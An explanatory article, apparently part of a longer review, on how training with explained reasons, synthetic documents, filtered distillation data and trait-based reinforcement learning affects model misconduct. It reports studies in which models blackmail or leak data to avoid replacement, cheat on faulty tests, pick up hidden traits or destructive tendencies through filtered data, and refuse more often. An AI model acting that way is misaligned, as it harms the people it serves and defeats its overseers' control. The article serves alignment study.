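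These responses discuss a violation without committing it, as when someone describes blackmail and rejects it. They therefore avoid the problem with warnings attached to vulnerable code, where the model learned to write the code along with the warning. The shop's agents can say, "I can't tell you where she lives, because she may not want you to know", but not "She lives at 14 Alder Road, which I mustn't tell you", because that reveals her address.

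Simply mentioning the violation may not help much. Kutasov and colleagues also quote a response written without the extra instructions. In it, the assistant refuses a suggestion in staff emails to sabotage a rival system and briefly says why, while the response from the altered data works through the assistant's duties one by one. These are single examples from large sets, so they don't show whether the misconduct fell because the responses named the violation, explained what is wrong with it, or did both. An experiment could separate these effects by comparing answers that praise honesty without mentioning sabotage to answers that name sabotage and reject it.

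### Explanations in documents and stories

Anthropic also tried giving the reasons in text other than demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that in situations its safety training hadn't covered, Claude relied on what pretraining had taught it about AI, including science fiction about dangerous machines. One piece of supporting evidence was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one honeypot when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

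The researchers trained base models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that act in accordance with it, then fine-tuned them on ordinary conversations. The stories explained why the AI acted as it did. They weren't about blackmail, and many described nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user. With a large, well-made set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The advantage persisted when the researchers continued training with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

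The instructions for writing the documents ruled out any quotation in which Claude behaves badly, because a model might learn from it that this is how it behaves. The documents therefore lowered the blackmail rate without showing Claude breaking a rule, though they could still discuss what the constitution forbids.

Li and colleagues combined documents with demonstrations and used a similar test. In this test, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. Their spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why an AI with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that its ends justify its means. The demonstrations were short conversations without tools. The table gives the average misconduct rates.

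| Model | Without this training | Demonstrations with reasoning | Documents, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

For Qwen2.5, neither the documents nor the demonstrations achieved nearly as much alone as they did together. For Qwen3, demonstrations that included the model's reasoning produced most of the reduction in misconduct by themselves. When Li and colleagues increased the number of these demonstrations to as many as 80,000, Qwen3 reached almost zero misconduct with or without the documents, though with them it needed only about a tenth as many demonstrations. This comparison used only one training run for each setting.

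In a comment on the forum version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, an author adds that these Qwen models had already learned to follow instructions before training on the documents. The method normally starts from a base model, as in the cheese experiment, so the result doesn't show how well the usual order works against misconduct.

Reasoning about rules also helped in Wu and colleagues' tests with disguised harmful requests. The model responded safely 58.9 percent of the time after a method that removed its reasoning, about 22 percentage points less often than after imitating reasoning about safety rules. Part of that gap could exist because reasoning gives the model more chance to examine a request before answering, regardless of what it has learned about the rules.

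### Whether explanations beat more rules

A developer with room for a longer spec could explain each rule or add more detailed rules. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many subrules and was as long as the second. They trained models on the same amount of text for each spec.

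Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct. They also made the models less likely to reinterpret their safety rules to justify something harmful, a fault that the bare rules had introduced. Qwen2.5 did this 20 percent of the time with bare rules, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6, 2 and 0 percent.

For the shop, a subrule might forbid agents to confirm a street name. An explanation would be that a former partner could use any clue to find a customer who has moved away. Both cover the caller who asks, "Is she still on Alder Road?" The explanation also covers someone who asks which bus stop the courier used, which the subrules would miss unless the shop had written one about bus stops.

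### When the documents did not help

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a much less encouraging experiment. OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 synthetic documents (340 million tokens) in which AIs choose the well-behaved option, with explanations of why they avoided the alternative. A second copy trained on documents about AIs that choose the bad option, and a third skipped this stage. All three then learned to solve problems in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

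On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On more realistic conversations, the copies with good and bad documents mostly scored about the same, and on tasks with tools, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly. On one broad test of concern for human well-being, the copy with bad documents even did better.

Several differences could explain why Anthropic and Li and colleagues saw larger effects than OpenAI did. OpenAI did not train its models on safety demonstrations after the documents, a step Li and colleagues had found necessary for their best results. OpenAI's documents also described fictional AIs rather than the rules that the trained model itself should follow. The results do agree on blackmail, where Anthropic measured its large improvement and where OpenAI's test was one of the few on which good documents clearly beat bad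 ones.

*Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* applies a similar recipe to Gemini 3 Flash. The model trained first on documents stating that Gemini has certain traits, then on conversations that demonstrate them. Fine-tuning on the conversations instilled traits that held even in situations unlike the training data. This again suggests that explanations work best alongside examples of the behavior.

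### Good answers written under a bad instruction

If the reasons in a demonstration can teach more than its outcome does, a demonstration with a good outcome can still teach something bad. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) tests this with programming problems. Each problem came with several test cases, one of them wrong, so a program could pass them all only by including a special case for the wrong one. Adding that special case is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the intended task.

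The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write solutions under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to cheat. The model cheated 28 percent of the time. They then sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and checked by hand for cheating that the automated judge had missed. This left 146 honest solutions with the reasoning that preceded them. They deleted the instruction to cheat and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions and their reasoning.

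On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than before training. When the researchers left the instruction in the training data, cheating fell. The final answers were honest in both cases, but half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases. In 32 percent of the texts, the model stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20 percent it noticed that one was wrong. In one text, the model says it could work around the wrong test but will write the correct program first.

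This can happen because the imitation loss pushes hardest on unlikely tokens. Without the instruction to cheat, the model rarely generates reasoning about passing tests by any means, so training pushes strongly toward such reasoning. The model already writes an honest program most of the time, so training adds little there. Suppose that before training, cheating comes up in the model's reasoning on 10 percent of problems, and the model cheats on 40 percent of those, or 4 percent overall. If training raises the first figure to 50 percent and cuts the second to 20 percent, the model cheats on 10 percent of all problems, even though every demonstration was honest.

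This account fits the results when other models were trained on the same solutions. GPT-4o cheated more afterward. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less, presumably because honest answers were so unlikely for them that training made those answers much more likely. But every model cheated more than it did after training with the instruction left in. The experiment covers only one kind of task, apart from a multiple-choice variant. It also doesn't include a version trained on the programs without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning caused the extra cheating.

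Kutasov and colleagues deleted their instructions to behave ethically before training the model, which is nearly the same procedure in the opposite direction. They also report that misconduct fell further when they put an instruction to "stop at nothing" in front of very good responses during training. In both experiments, the model learned from the difference between the response it was trained on and the one it would normally have written for that prompt.

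Another difference is that Anthropic's responses explain why misconduct is wrong, while many of the programming solutions discuss passing a faulty test and then avoid cheating without explaining why. If the shop's demonstrations show an agent wondering whether to give out the address, they should also show her reason for deciding against it.

### Traits that pass through a filter

Anyone who reads reasoning about test cases can see it, but in what Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning, a reader of the training data would find no sign of the trait being passed on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A "teacher" model gets a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student", another copy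 of the same model without that prompt, learns to imitate the lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the student may then answer "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues explain this by the parameters the teacher and student share. The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it writes. When the student starts from the same parameters, a small training step toward imitating those numbers also tends to make it more like the teacher in other ways. A demonstration can make related text more likely in a similar way, but here the demonstration is a list of numbers and the related text is about animals.

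The effect can be large but fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, wolves appeared in 8.9 percent of a student model's answers before training and up to 50.4 percent afterward. When they removed the default system prompt used in training, the rate dropped to 12.9 percent. The effect also depended on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. It was strongest when this addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters.

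In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree that the effect needs low-rank adaptation. They produced it by fine-tuning all the parameters of a much smaller model, Pythia-160M. They also found a far weaker effect between models with different starting parameters, training data or designs. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of the students showed the preference more strongly than any comparison model, usually by tens of percentage points. With different starting parameters and data order, only 19 percent did, and their typical gain was less than one point.

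Some of the signal is just how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. In Pythia models, this preserved between 40 and 92 percent of the effect, so the student had mostly learned which numbers the teacher used most. In another family of models, it preserved at most 36 percent.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) examines a model that leaks confidential information, which is closer to the shop's problem than a liking for wolves, since liking wolves breaks no rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records of an agent using software tools, and some records included harmful steps, such as slowing down another user's program. Dixit then had Gemini remove every harmful step. Some copies of Llama 3.3 70B were fine-tuned on the original records, some on the cleaned records, and others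 on records that were harmless from the start. The table shows how often each copy leaked in a test scenario.

| Training data | Leaks |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.6% |
| A public set of tool-use examples | 7.3% |
| Harmless records by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless records by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful records with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful records, unchanged | 24.9% |

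Removing the harmful steps made practically no difference. Dixit concludes that the bad tendency was spread throughout the records. But more than half of the increase also appeared with Gemini's harmless records, so much of the increase had nothing to do with a harmful instruction. The test also used a single prompt, and a thousand samples from it give a precise rate for that prompt but can't show whether another scenario would produce the same ranking. The fine-tuned models showed no scheming in a separate set of tests.

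Two other studies tried stricter filters. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a setup where the student writes its own text and learns from the probabilities that a misaligned teacher gives to each next token. The filter discarded the student's misaligned outputs, which were 15 to 20 percent of the total. A Llama model's later rate of misbehavior was 39.6 percent with the filter and 39.3 percent without it. The filter may have made little difference because the teacher's probabilities carry information about its tendencies even on innocent text.

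In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student agents trained on a teacher's filtered records learned to prefer destructive actions. An added AI auditor found only one more bad record out of 1,200. The students' rate of destructive actions was 41.8 percent with the auditor and 35.5 percent without, but results varied so much between training runs that this difference means little. But when the teacher had learned to be destructive only after a trigger phrase, its students didn't pick up the behavior.

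A shop that buys demonstrations should therefore ask both whether they contain leaks and how the supplier made them. If a model wrote them under an instruction to satisfy callers no matter what, the transcripts that remain after the leaking ones are deleted may still carry some of that tendency. Having a careful model rewrite the demonstrations, as Anthropic did with its advice, might help more than filtering them again, though none of these studies compared the two.

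### Rewarding good behavior across many subjects

Developers can also teach general principles by scoring a model's own answers. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote realistic conversations that each called for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction or caution about irreversible harm, in 12 subjects including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for what a good answer should do and which failures it should avoid. These conversations replaced 5 percent of the material in an ordinary reinforcement learning run.

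The new model did better than a model with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and beneficial behavior. Its average advantage across all 53 tests was 9.1 percentage points. A version that trained only on health conversations improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, so its training, like Anthropic's advice, transferred to very different situations. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 13.6 to 40.0 percent.

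Some of the change was greater caution. The refusal rate rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the safety tests and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday conversations. Caution can't explain all of the improvement, because the new model scored better on 19 of 20 tests even when the researchers counted only prompts that neither model refused.

The most informative comparison trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the chosen traits. This model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the chosen traits improved on seven. As with Anthropic's unrevised advice, exposure to difficult situations helped little unless the training favored good ways of handling them.

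Reinforcement learning also penalizes answers that score badly, so these results don't show that positive examples are enough. The criteria also specified which failures the grader should look for. Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't train a version that only imitated the best-scoring answers, so it's unclear how much of the improvement depended on penalizing the rest.
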